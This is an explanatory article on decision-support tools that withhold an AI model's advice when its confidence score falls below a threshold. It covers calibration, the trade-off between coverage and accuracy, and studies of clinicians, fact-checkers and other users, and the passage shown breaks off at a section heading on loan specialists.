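# Withholding AI advice when the model's confidence is low

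## What withholding advice below a threshold means

Withholding is a design for decision-support software, which advises a person, such as a doctor, loan officer or fact-checker, who then makes the decision. For each case, a model produces an answer and a numerical estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. The person sees the answer only if the estimate reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the person sees nothing from the model, or only a notice that the AI has withheld its advice (an abstention message), and decides alone.

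Withholding advice is meant to stop people from following bad advice. The idea is much older than current AI, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may decline to answer, notes that researchers were already studying it in 1970. It has drawn new interest because developers mostly optimise AI systems to respond every time, even when the response is unlikely to be correct, as Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They also distinguish the policy, which is the rule that picks the cases on which the system gives no advice, from the regime, which is what users learn about that rule and what it is like to work with a tool that advises on only some cases. Two hospitals could run the same policy under different regimes, for instance if one explained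 the missing advice to its staff and the other did not.

### Four workflows

A model and a person can share a stream of cases in several ways, and withholding is easiest to understand next to the alternatives.

| Workflow | What the person sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The case | The person, on every case |
| AI advises on every case | The case and the AI's answer | The person, on every case |
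| AI advises above a threshold | The AI's answer on confident cases; nothing, or an abstention message, on the rest | The person, on every case |
| AI decides confident cases | Only the cases the AI does not decide | The AI on confident cases, the person on the rest |

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three rows of the table in a survey of 259 hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments. The AI scored pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease separately as possible causes, so it could withhold only part of its advice on a case. For example, a clinician could see advice on two of the conditions and the words "the model defers to you" on the third.

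Wildlife conservation provides an example of the last row. Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti take far more pictures than people can sort, and about seven in ten contain no animal. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a group of models to score each picture from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal). The AI's label stood if the score was near either end, and the picture went to a person if the score fell in a middle band. The researchers chose the band so that about 1% of pictures went to people. They estimated that people would then sort about 1,000 pictures a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most 3 hours instead of 302.

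Both teams call their design "selective prediction", although the clinicians decided every case and the people sorting pictures would decide only one in a hundred. Withholding changes what the person sees, while routing, which sends each case either to the AI or to a person, changes who decides. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, draw the same distinction between assistance, as when a radiologist consults a computer's reading of a scan, and delegation, as in online content moderation, where a model removes the obvious violations and people judge the ambiguous posts. They add a third arrangement, combination, in which a formula merges the person's answer with the model's, as astronomers have done to identify images of supernovae.

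### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely a model's answer is to be right. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph "zebra" with a score of 0.9. In a typical neural network classifier, the last layer gives every possible label a positive number, and these numbers add up to 1. The classifier chooses the label with the largest number, and that number is the confidence score. With a language model, a developer who has access to the model's internals can read the probabilities it assigns to each piece of text. Companies that sell access to their models often keep those probabilities private, so users can only ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

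Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, its answers with confidence p are right with probability p. An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that average confidence was close to accuracy in a small network of a 1990s design, but well above accuracy in a much deeper and more accurate network.

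Stated numbers from language models vary just as much. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 four-option questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked for an answer and a probability each time. They graded the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among Google's newer releases at the time. The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration, but if a model scores worse than this guesser, its stated probabilities should not be used as they stand.

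The software shows advice only when the model's confidence score is at or above a threshold. Suppose a bank sets the threshold at 90%. A loan officer will see an answer with a score of 93% but not one with a score of 88%. If the model is overconfident, the answers the officer sees will be right less often than the bank expects.

Calibration alone does not make a threshold useful, however. A model that is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and scores every answer 80% is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For a threshold to work, right answers should tend to score higher than wrong ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) make this point in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* when they defend the last-layer number as a confidence score, even though some researchers object to reading it as a probability.

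### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI and a person working without AI each answer the same 1,000 cases, and each case has one right answer. The AI's confidence score reaches the threshold on 600 cases, where we call it "confident," and falls below the threshold on the other 400, where we call it "unsure."

| | Cases | AI right | Person right, with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 600 | 570 (95%) | 450 (75%) |
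| AI unsure | 400 | 230 (57.5%) | 250 (62.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 700 (70%) |

Coverage is the share of cases on which the AI gives its answer, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Selective accuracy is the AI's accuracy on those cases, here 570 of 600, or 95%. Unaided accuracy is how often a person is right without AI, here 70%. The AI is more accurate than the person overall but less accurate on the 400 cases where its answer is withheld. If the person answers those 400 and gets 250 right, the total is 820 right answers, or 82%, which is better than either would do alone.

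Real systems can show a much larger gap in accuracy. Bondi and colleagues found that the AI was 97.8% accurate on the camera pictures it would have labelled itself, but 57.7% accurate on the 1,297 pictures, out of about 150,000, that it would have passed to people.

The 82% rests on the assumption that people do just as well on the 400 when an AI is part of the workflow as they did without one. Much of the dispute over withholding is about this assumption. Researchers have usually estimated the value of the design by simulation, as Jabbour and colleagues describe. They collect answers from people and from the AI separately, on all the cases, and then combine the two sets, so no one in the simulation is told that the AI has withheld its advice. A person who is told this might try harder, thinking the case must be difficult, or might take the silence as a sign that there is nothing to find.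 Bondi and colleagues and Jabbour and colleagues each tested the assumption, and it did not fully hold in either experiment.

If the person gets 230 of the 400 right instead of 250, a drop from 62.5% to 57.5%, the team scores 80%, no better than the AI alone. Under routing, the AI's 570 right answers count automatically, but under withholding the person still decides those 600 cases. The team therefore reaches 82% only if the person accepts the advice on all 600, or corrects at least one of the AI's 30 mistakes for every right answer they reject.

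Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure both, uses the same definitions. In the example, a person over-relies by going along with one of the AI's 30 confident mistakes and under-relies by overruling one of its 570 correct answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when wrong advice changes a person's correct first answer, which leaves out people who would have made the mistake anyway.

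Hiding the 400 answers removes 170 wrong ones that someone might have followed, but also 230 right ones. Any threshold on an imperfect score hides some correct advice, and experiments can easily understate how much. To isolate how clinicians react to withheld advice, Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide. Only about 11% of the predictions they withheld were correct, compared with 57.5% in the 1,000-case example.

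Whether withholding helps also depends on whether the person or the model performs better. In the simulation in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, hiding poor predictions worked better than showing everything when the human outperformed the model, but showing everything worked better when the model outperformed the human. The example fits neither case neatly, because the AI performs better than the person overall but worse on the cases it would leave to them.

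### Coverage against selective accuracy

Lowering the threshold means the model gives more answers, and the additional ones have lower scores. In the example, lowering it to zero raises coverage from 60% to 100% but cuts selective accuracy from 95% to 80%, because only 57.5% of the 400 additional answers are right.

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured how a network's error rate rises as it answers more questions, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The user chooses a maximum error rate, and their method searches a set of labelled examples for a confidence threshold that keeps errors below it with high probability (99.9% in their experiments). With a target of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 3%, it answered 89.7% and got 2.6% wrong, and at 6% it answered 97.8% and got 5.7% wrong. Raising the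 target from 1% to 6% led the network to answer another 19% of the images, and these figures imply that it got about a quarter of those wrong.

Raising the threshold does the reverse, and it can increase selective accuracy while making the team's result worse. Suppose a stricter threshold in the example leaves the AI confident on only 300 cases, with 294 right. Selective accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, but the person now faces 700 cases alone. They still get 250 of the original 400 right. At their usual 75%, they get 225 of the 300 new ones right, where the AI would have got 276. The team's total falls to 769 right answers, or 76.9%, which is lower than the AI's score on its own.

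*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two common ways to choose a point on this scale. An operator can cap the error rate and maximize coverage, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did, or set a minimum coverage and minimize errors. The camera project is close to the second, since people had limited time to review the pictures the AI passed on. Chow's rule, the classic answer from 1970, instead starts from the harm done by a mistake and the harm done by declining to answer.

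### Four positions on what to do with uncertain advice

Some designers would hide the AI's answer on the 400 unsure cases because they think the person does better without a suggestion that is wrong nearly half the time.

Others would show all 1,000 answers, each with its score or a category such as "low confidence", so that the person can weigh the advice before deciding. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) treats an answer shown with its score as the standard form of AI assistance.

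Advocates of routing would let the AI decide the 600 by itself and spend people's time on the 400.

The remaining view is that the AI should advise only where the advice will probably improve the person's decision, whatever the AI's own score. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) compare the person's expected error with and without the advice. They would show the advice where it reduces that error, and if there is a limit on how often the system may advise, they would choose the cases with the largest reduction. In the 600 confident cases, the person would have been right 450 times without help. Advice can correct the person only in the other 150, and a confidence score does not show which ones.

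## The case for hiding uncertain advice

Designers who would hide the AI's answer on the 400 unsure cases rely on four claims:

1. Wrong advice pulls people away from answers they would have got right alone.
2. People cannot reliably tell wrong advice from right advice, so showing everything and trusting them to ignore the bad part does not work.
3. Wrong advice is concentrated among answers with low confidence scores, so a threshold can remove much of it at little cost.
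4. A person who gets no advice on a case decides it as well as if there were no AI.

If all four claims are true, withholding advice means people answer unaided in the cases where assistance does more harm than good. The evidence is strong for the first claim and thin for the last.

### How wrong advice costs right answers

Clinicians lose accuracy when they get advice from a faulty model. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan, systematically biased predictions cut diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's trade-press report *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The loss was still about nine points when explanations accompanied the biased predictions. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points.

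AI advice can lower accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong even when average accuracy barely changes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people judge 3,957 items typical of AI oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer. In one condition, raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong by itself, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right.

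In a second form of help, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. As with the first form of help, though, their accuracy fell on the questions the model got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one dataset, raters recognised 89.7% of dangerous plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop.

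### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Advice can do harm even when the person would not have answered correctly without it. Someone who does not know can say so, and in a hospital or a bank might then order another test or ask a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how AI advice affects this choice.

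Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, was almost always wrong. Reliance is usually hard to study because following a good adviser is sensible, and this choice of questions avoids that problem.

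In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the AI. A repeat with pre-recorded AI answers gave 44% and 3%. The fourth study is closest to a decision-support tool, because the AI's answer appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it. Half of the participants in that study gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

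| Fourth study | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The last column is the remainder after the first two. Without money at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27% to 7%, so the advice not only filled gaps in people's knowledge but also replaced answers that some of them would have got right. Money made people somewhat more careful, but they still fell well short of people with no AI.

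In the second study, people with access to AI were right far less often than people without it but were more confident, rating their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6.

These results support withholding, but they come from an extreme setting. The AI was almost always wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. In the 1,000-case example, even the unsure advice is right 57.5% of the time. The experiments also had no condition in which the AI answered some questions and withheld its advice on others, so they measure the harm of showing bad advice but not how well hiding it would work.

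### Telling bad advice from good

Hiding bad advice would be unnecessary if people could spot it themselves, but their ability to do so is limited. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to a right answer, they would have been right on only about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always agreed with the AI.

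In the same figures, participants lost 15.3 points by following wrong advice and 20.8 by rejecting right advice, and hiding uncertain answers does not reduce the larger loss.

Offering alternatives does not help much either. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong while another of the three candidates was right. In those cases, on a set of questions about deceptive AI models, only 11% of raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one, even though the screen did not show which answer Sonnet preferred.

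Warnings about AI errors give some protection. Regulators count on human oversight to catch an AI's mistakes, as Vicente and Matute (2026) note in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In their third experiment, people who saw a warning message took on less of the AI's bias, but people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked without it. Whether the AI's mistakes were false positives or false negatives made no significant difference. Vicente and Matute still recommend warnings, since the alternative is often to tell users only how accurate the system is.

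A more specific warning can work much better if it appears on the advice that is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which an AI placed puzzle pieces on a person's instructions. Participants who could not see the board and read only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong placements, and their ratings separated right from wrong no better than chance. The researchers then rewrote the messages to describe the chosen piece precisely and added an expression of doubt to the wrong placements. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while participants still accepted 74% of the right ones.

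The researchers could do this because they knew which placements were wrong. When they instead used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to express doubt, which flagged errors only slightly better than chance, participants deferred to it without making better decisions. A threshold for hiding advice would have to use the same kind of signal. A score too inaccurate for placing warnings is also too inaccurate for choosing which advice to hide, so this experiment supports withholding over warnings only if people ignore accurate warnings more than they did here.

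### An experiment with knee scans

The most detailed estimate of what withholding could achieve comes from a laboratory experiment that a team at Peking University Third Hospital in Beijing published in 2023. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 MRI scans and decided whether the knee's anterior cruciate ligament had ruptured. Nine were senior specialists in sports medicine, 16 were training in it, and 15 were orthopaedic doctors without that training. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with AI and once without it, in random order and 14 days apart.

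The AI gave each scan an output from 0 to 1. Doctors can find such numbers hard to interpret, so the team divided the scale into nine parts and calculated the percentage of 2,273 earlier scans in each part that the AI had diagnosed correctly. The screen showed the relevant percentage next to the AI's diagnosis, with a coloured bar. Before the test, the team warned the clinicians not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low, and told them that diagnoses with 25% or 50% confidence were highly unreliable.

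AI help raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and that of the orthopaedic doctors without sports training from 79.0% to 95.5%. The clinicians still made 290 mistakes across 8,000 readings with AI help. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had diagnosed the scan correctly alone, then gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's wrong one. The team calls this automation bias, which corresponds to the stricter definition of over-reliance given earlier. In another 833 readings, the clinician corrected a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's right one.

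When clinicians had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer about a quarter of the time. The problem was worst for AI outputs between about 0.05 and 0.53, where the screen showed 25% confidence. In that range clinicians did worse with the AI than without it, despite the label, the coloured bar and the warning. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed later accepted that the AI had misled them.

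To work out which outputs to hide, the team sorted the 8,000 readings into three outcomes: the AI misled the clinician, the AI corrected the clinician, or neither. They then fitted a statistical model, an ordinal logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each outcome from three things:

- the AI's output
- the clinician's group (specialist, trainee or neither)
- the difficulty of the scan, measured as the share of the 40 clinicians who misread it without AI

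When the AI's output was below 0.10 or above 0.88, it was more likely to correct a clinician than to mislead one. Between those values, it was more likely to mislead. The team's rule hides the AI's diagnosis in this middle range, which included 16 of the 200 scans.

The clinicians never worked under this rule, so the team estimated its effect by taking each clinician's AI-assisted answers and replacing those on the 16 scans with the same clinician's answers without AI.

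| Out of 8,000 readings | AI shown on every scan | AI hidden on 16 scans (estimate) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misled the clinician | 132 | 77 | −41.7% |
| AI corrected the clinician | 833 | 806 | −3.2% |
| All mistakes | 290 | 265 | −8.6% |

The results support the third claim, since 8% of the scans accounted for about 42% of the misleading events. The other 77 events happened on scans where the AI's output was near one end of the scale, so hiding uncertain advice would not prevent them. Although misleading events fall by 41.7%, mistakes across all readings fall only from 3.6% to 3.3%, after the AI had already brought them down from 12.8%. The team also chose the range and measured its benefit on the same readings, which tends to make a rule look better than it would on new ones.

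The estimate assumes the fourth claim is true. Clinicians spent 14.0 seconds on a scan without AI and 9.4 seconds with it. Clinicians used to the faster pace may not slow down for the few scans where the AI gives no advice. The clinician and camera-picture experiments already cast doubt on the claim.

### Cases that are hard for the model and for people

A model is often unsure because a case is difficult, and the person may get a difficult case wrong too. Hiding the AI's answer then leaves the person to make a decision alone that is even less reliable than the AI's weak advice.

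*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) is an early study of whether showing people an AI's confidence improves their decisions. It asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made a prediction on 40 cases, drawn equally from five bands of AI confidence, and then chose between that prediction and the AI's. Workers who saw the AI's confidence score relied on the AI more when the score was high, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate. Alone, the workers got 65% right and the AI got 75%. The AI was more accurate in every band, though by less in the low ones, so workers who rejected an unsure AI's prediction had no better one to use instead.

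The task made this outcome likely. The workers were new to it and relied on a table of statistics drawn from the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by withholding marital status from the model, but this made the model only one point less accurate and did not significantly change how much people trusted it.

Results are similar with newer models and harder questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared online participants with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long documents, reasoning and deception. The AI got 68.9% of the test questions right and people got 49.9%. On the 191 questions where the AI was least confident, roughly the bottom tenth of each dataset, its accuracy fell to 37.7%, which supports the third claim, but people's accuracy also fell,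 to 28.4%. The AI's lead narrowed from 19 points to about nine.

On these questions, showing advice was better than hiding it. When participants saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on tasks where the AI's suggestions were right and did not fall where they were wrong, probably because people who get only 28% right on their own have few correct answers that bad advice could change. On the whole set, the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions.

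Shi and colleagues found that unaided people were right on about 76% of the items that Sonnet got right and 36.7% of those it got wrong. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The correlation between the errors of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, was 0.60. People are therefore a more independent check on a model than a second model is, but they still find many of the same items hard.

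Results differed for the knee scans, possibly because the clinicians had specialist training or years of practice and saw the patient's medical history alongside the scan. The rule's estimated benefit was also greater for clinicians who were more accurate without AI. Mistakes fell by 12.1% among the senior specialists, who were 96.5% accurate without AI, and by 5.2% among the orthopaedic doctors without sports training, who were 79.0% accurate.

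The figures from Shi and colleagues give a rough estimate of how inaccurate advice must be before hiding it helps. With Sonnet's candidates, raters lost 16.1 points on the items that Sonnet got wrong and gained 7.3 points on the items it got right. If these effects stay the same on every kind of item, the losses outweigh the gains on any group of items where Sonnet is less than about 69% accurate, so raters would do better there without its candidates. With Gemini's subtasks, the loss was 14.4 points and the gain 11.5, so the threshold is about 56%.

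The AI in the 1,000-case example is right on 57.5% of its 400 unsure cases, between these two figures. With help like Sonnet's, the person would do better if the tool hid its advice on those cases, but with help like Gemini's, they would do very slightly better if the tool showed it.

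## The case for always showing advice with a score or a category

The raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers could not tell how confident the model was in each one. Designers who favor showing advice on every case want to display that confidence. A person could then treat an answer marked 55% likely to be right as weak evidence and rely more on one marked 95%. Hiding the 55% answer would deprive the person of that weak evidence.

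This position is based on a principle from decision theory that extra information cannot, on average, make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse, because the reasoner can always ignore it. Economists call such a reasoner a Bayesian, someone who gives each piece of evidence exactly the weight that probability theory assigns to it. A 55% score would change a Bayesian's answer only if the other evidence was almost evenly balanced.

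In practice, people can do worse with a score than without one. They may give it the wrong weight, as when clinicians reading knee scans dropped correct answers for AI diagnoses labelled 25% confident. They may also put in less effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI advice cut recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and accuracy was higher with less precise advice.

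### A curve that shows when hiding helps

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, economists at MIT and the Wharton School, study tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a statement is true or false. In their model, whether to show or hide the AI's advice depends only on the shape of one curve. For each statement, the AI gives a calibrated probability x that the statement is true. The curve, V(x), is the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x.

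The number x is the probability the AI gives that the statement is true, and its confidence score is whichever is larger, x or 1 − x. If x is 0.9, the AI is 90% confident that the statement is true, and if x is 0.1, it is 90% confident that the statement is false. Advice is least certain when x is near 0.5, so a confidence threshold of 70% hides every x between 0.3 and 0.7.

Someone who knows the rule for hiding scores can infer from missing advice that the score x lies in the hidden range, and their best estimate of it is the average of the hidden scores. In the model, hiding a range of scores therefore has the same effect as replacing each of them with that average, which economists call pooling.

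Suppose the AI gives 100 statements a probability of 0.4 and another 100 a probability of 0.6. The tool can show these scores, or pool them so that the person knows only that the average is 0.5. The table shows the results of both options for two invented groups of people.

| | V(0.4) | V(0.6) | Right out of 200, scores shown | V(0.5) | Right out of 200, scores pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the score as a hint | 66% | 66% | 132 | 62% | 124 |
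| People who copy the AI | 60% | 60% | 120 | 65% | 130 |

The first group checks each statement and uses the score when the evidence is balanced. The mean of V(0.4) and V(0.6) is 66%, which is higher than V(0.5), so pooling leads to eight fewer right answers. The second group follows whichever answer the score favours and is right 60% of the time. A score of 0.5 favours neither answer, so they check the statement themselves and are right 65% of the time. For this group, pooling leads to ten more right answers.

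Whether pooling improves accuracy depends on how the graph of V compares with a straight line joining two of its points. Pooling lowers accuracy if the curve is below the line, as it is for the first group, where V is convex, and raises accuracy if the curve is above it.

The same comparison covers every honest way of hiding scores, because each one replaces some scores with averages. In the paper's notation, F is the distribution of the AI's scores and G is the distribution of the probabilities that people see. The designer can choose any G that is a "mean-preserving contraction" of F, meaning that it comes from averaging scores together, and wants the G with the largest ∫V(x)dG(x). Showing every score gives ∫V(x)dF(x), and showing none gives V(φ), where φ is the overall share of true statements. If V is convex everywhere, averaging never raises the integral, so the best choice is to show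 every score.

For an ideal reasoner whose own evidence is independent of the AI's, V is convex and never drops below the larger of x and 1 − x, the accuracy of copying the AI. If V does drop below that level, people would do better to copy the AI, and the designer can gain by letting the AI decide.

Agarwal and colleagues also draw the curve that would justify withholding. It is high near 0.5, dips on either side, and rises again towards 0 and 1. This shape can arise if people work hard when the AI is undecided but relax as soon as it favours one answer. The shape of real curves depends on the people and the task, so it has to be measured.

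### The fact-checking experiment

To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people on the research platform Prolific to judge 30 statements each in July 2024. The statements came from a database of about 42,000 Wikipedia-based claims, of which 65.4% were true. Participants saw the AI's probability for each statement and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with the accuracy of their probability estimates. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers took the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false" and calibrated them against the known answers.

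The estimated curve of people's accuracy was close to convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. People were less accurate than they would have been by copying the AI when x was under 0.33 or over 0.69, and more accurate between those values. At x = 0.5, for example, they got 62% right, while copying the AI would have given 50%.

The researchers used the curve to design five policies and predict the accuracy of each. In September 2024 they tested the predictions on 2,000 new people, who judged eight statements under each policy.

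| What the person sees | Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share of all statements that are true (65%) | The person, on every statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| The AI's exact probability | The person, on every statement | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% ("Stoplight") | The person, on every statement | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| The AI's exact probability on uncertain statements | The AI on confident statements, the person on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
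| 57% on every uncertain statement | The AI on confident statements, the person on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

When people decided every statement, seeing the exact score raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points compared with no AI. Full disclosure was the best of these policies in theory, but in practice its accuracy differed from Stoplight's by only 0.2 points, which is well within chance. GPT-4o deciding alone was more accurate than either, at 73.3%.

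Stoplight could match the exact score because the estimated V looks roughly like three joined straight lines. On a straight stretch, the mean of V(0.4) and V(0.6) equals V(0.5), so pooling those scores loses nothing. Each of the three signals corresponds to one stretch, and together they give people nearly all the information they could use.

The fourth and fifth policies differ only in whether people see individual scores on the statements the AI is uncertain about. Showing those scores added 0.2 points, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about added 2.6 points over full disclosure with no automation.

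None of the five is the ordinary withholding design, but the curve can still be used to predict its accuracy. A tool that pools the middle scores and shows the others exactly gives people more information than Stoplight but less than full disclosure. If V is convex, its accuracy should fall between the 73.2% predicted for Stoplight and the 73.5% predicted for full disclosure. Hiding uncertain advice would then lower accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. This weakens the case for always showing advice, because nearly all the benefit in the experiment came from confident advice, which a withholding tool would show anyway.

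Hiding the scores did not help either, because the extra effort it prompted made little difference. People spent about 45 seconds on a statement when they saw exact scores and 48 when they saw none. They spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain that a statement was true than when its score was 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort lowered the accuracy of people's own judgement by only about 0.1 points, though the loss was 2.7 points on the few statements the AI thought were probably false. Hiding scores would help in this way only if seeing them reduced effort much more, as it did among the recruiters.

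People lost more accuracy by being overconfident in their own judgement than by giving the AI too little weight. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. In the researchers' model, correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the underweighting would add only 0.1. An earlier study by Agarwal and others found the reverse among radiologists, who judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. A score may therefore be least useful to the experts who most often make the decisions.

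### The same people with a better AI

GPT-4o is more than two years old, and the August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. The researchers kept the V curve from 2024 and replaced GPT-4o's scores with Sol's on a sample of 5,000 statements, without running a new experiment with people.

| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
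|---|---|---|
| AI decides every statement | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Person decides every statement and sees the exact score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident statements; person sees the score and decides the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people in the third row | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People who saw GPT-4o's scores did slightly better than the AI alone, but with Sol they would do 3.4 points worse than the AI alone because they would overrule good advice too often. Showing every score is still better than giving people no AI, but it looks worse than letting the AI decide, where that is allowed. Few of Sol's scores are near the middle of the scale, so the choice between hiding and showing uncertain advice affects fewer statements.

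These figures assume that a person who sees "80%" from Sol behaves like one who saw "80%" from GPT-4o. People who have used stronger models since 2024 might trust the number more. Sol also had to state its probability in words, and such answers often seem to be rounded. GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 73.3% to 67.5% when it states a probability this way instead of having its internal probabilities read. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and attributed 12 to a wrong or ambiguous label in the database.

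### Whether the curve holds when the tool shows less

The predictions depend on the assumption that V stays the same whatever the tool hides. A person who sees 0.7 must be equally accurate whether 0.7 is the AI's exact score or the average of a pool containing 0.5 and 0.9. The wording must not affect accuracy either, as long as it conveys the same probability.

The assumption fails if the person and the AI find the same cases easy. In the extreme case, the two always have identical information. If a tool pools statements that the AI is certain are true with an equal number that it is certain are false, their average score is 0.5, but the person still judges them all correctly. On statements that the AI scores at exactly 0.5, the person can only guess. In the experiment, people's judgements and the AI's were only weakly correlated, at 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones.

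Most of the predictions held. Measured accuracy was within 1.6 points of the prediction for all five policies, and the predictions for individual signals were also close. The curve predicted that people would get 73% right when Stoplight gave them 24% and 79% right when it gave them 81%, and they got 73% and 78%. A method that assumes people do as well on a case with advice as without it would have predicted 61% and 74%.

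The curve was most clearly wrong about the policy with no AI, where it predicted that people would get 67.3% right and they got 68.9%. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people. The prediction came from statements with a score near 65%, which are harder than average. The curve therefore overestimated the benefit of showing scores, predicting 6.2 points when the measured benefit was 3.5. Part of that gap arose because people who saw the scores did worse in the second stage than in the first.

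This problem should be smaller for a tool that hides only the middle scores, because it does not mix easy statements with hard ones. The result of the policy that gave "57%" on every uncertain statement supports this, since it was almost exactly as predicted.

The experiment did not test wording. Every signal was a probability, which the researchers chose partly to avoid effects of language, so participants never saw an abstention message. People who see "57%" know that the AI leans slightly towards "true," but when the AI withholds its advice, they have to work out what the score might have been. A clinician who assumes that no advice means there is nothing to find treats x as near 0 rather than near the middle. V predicts the effect of withholding only for people who interpret the missing advice correctly.

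### A yes or no for loan specialists

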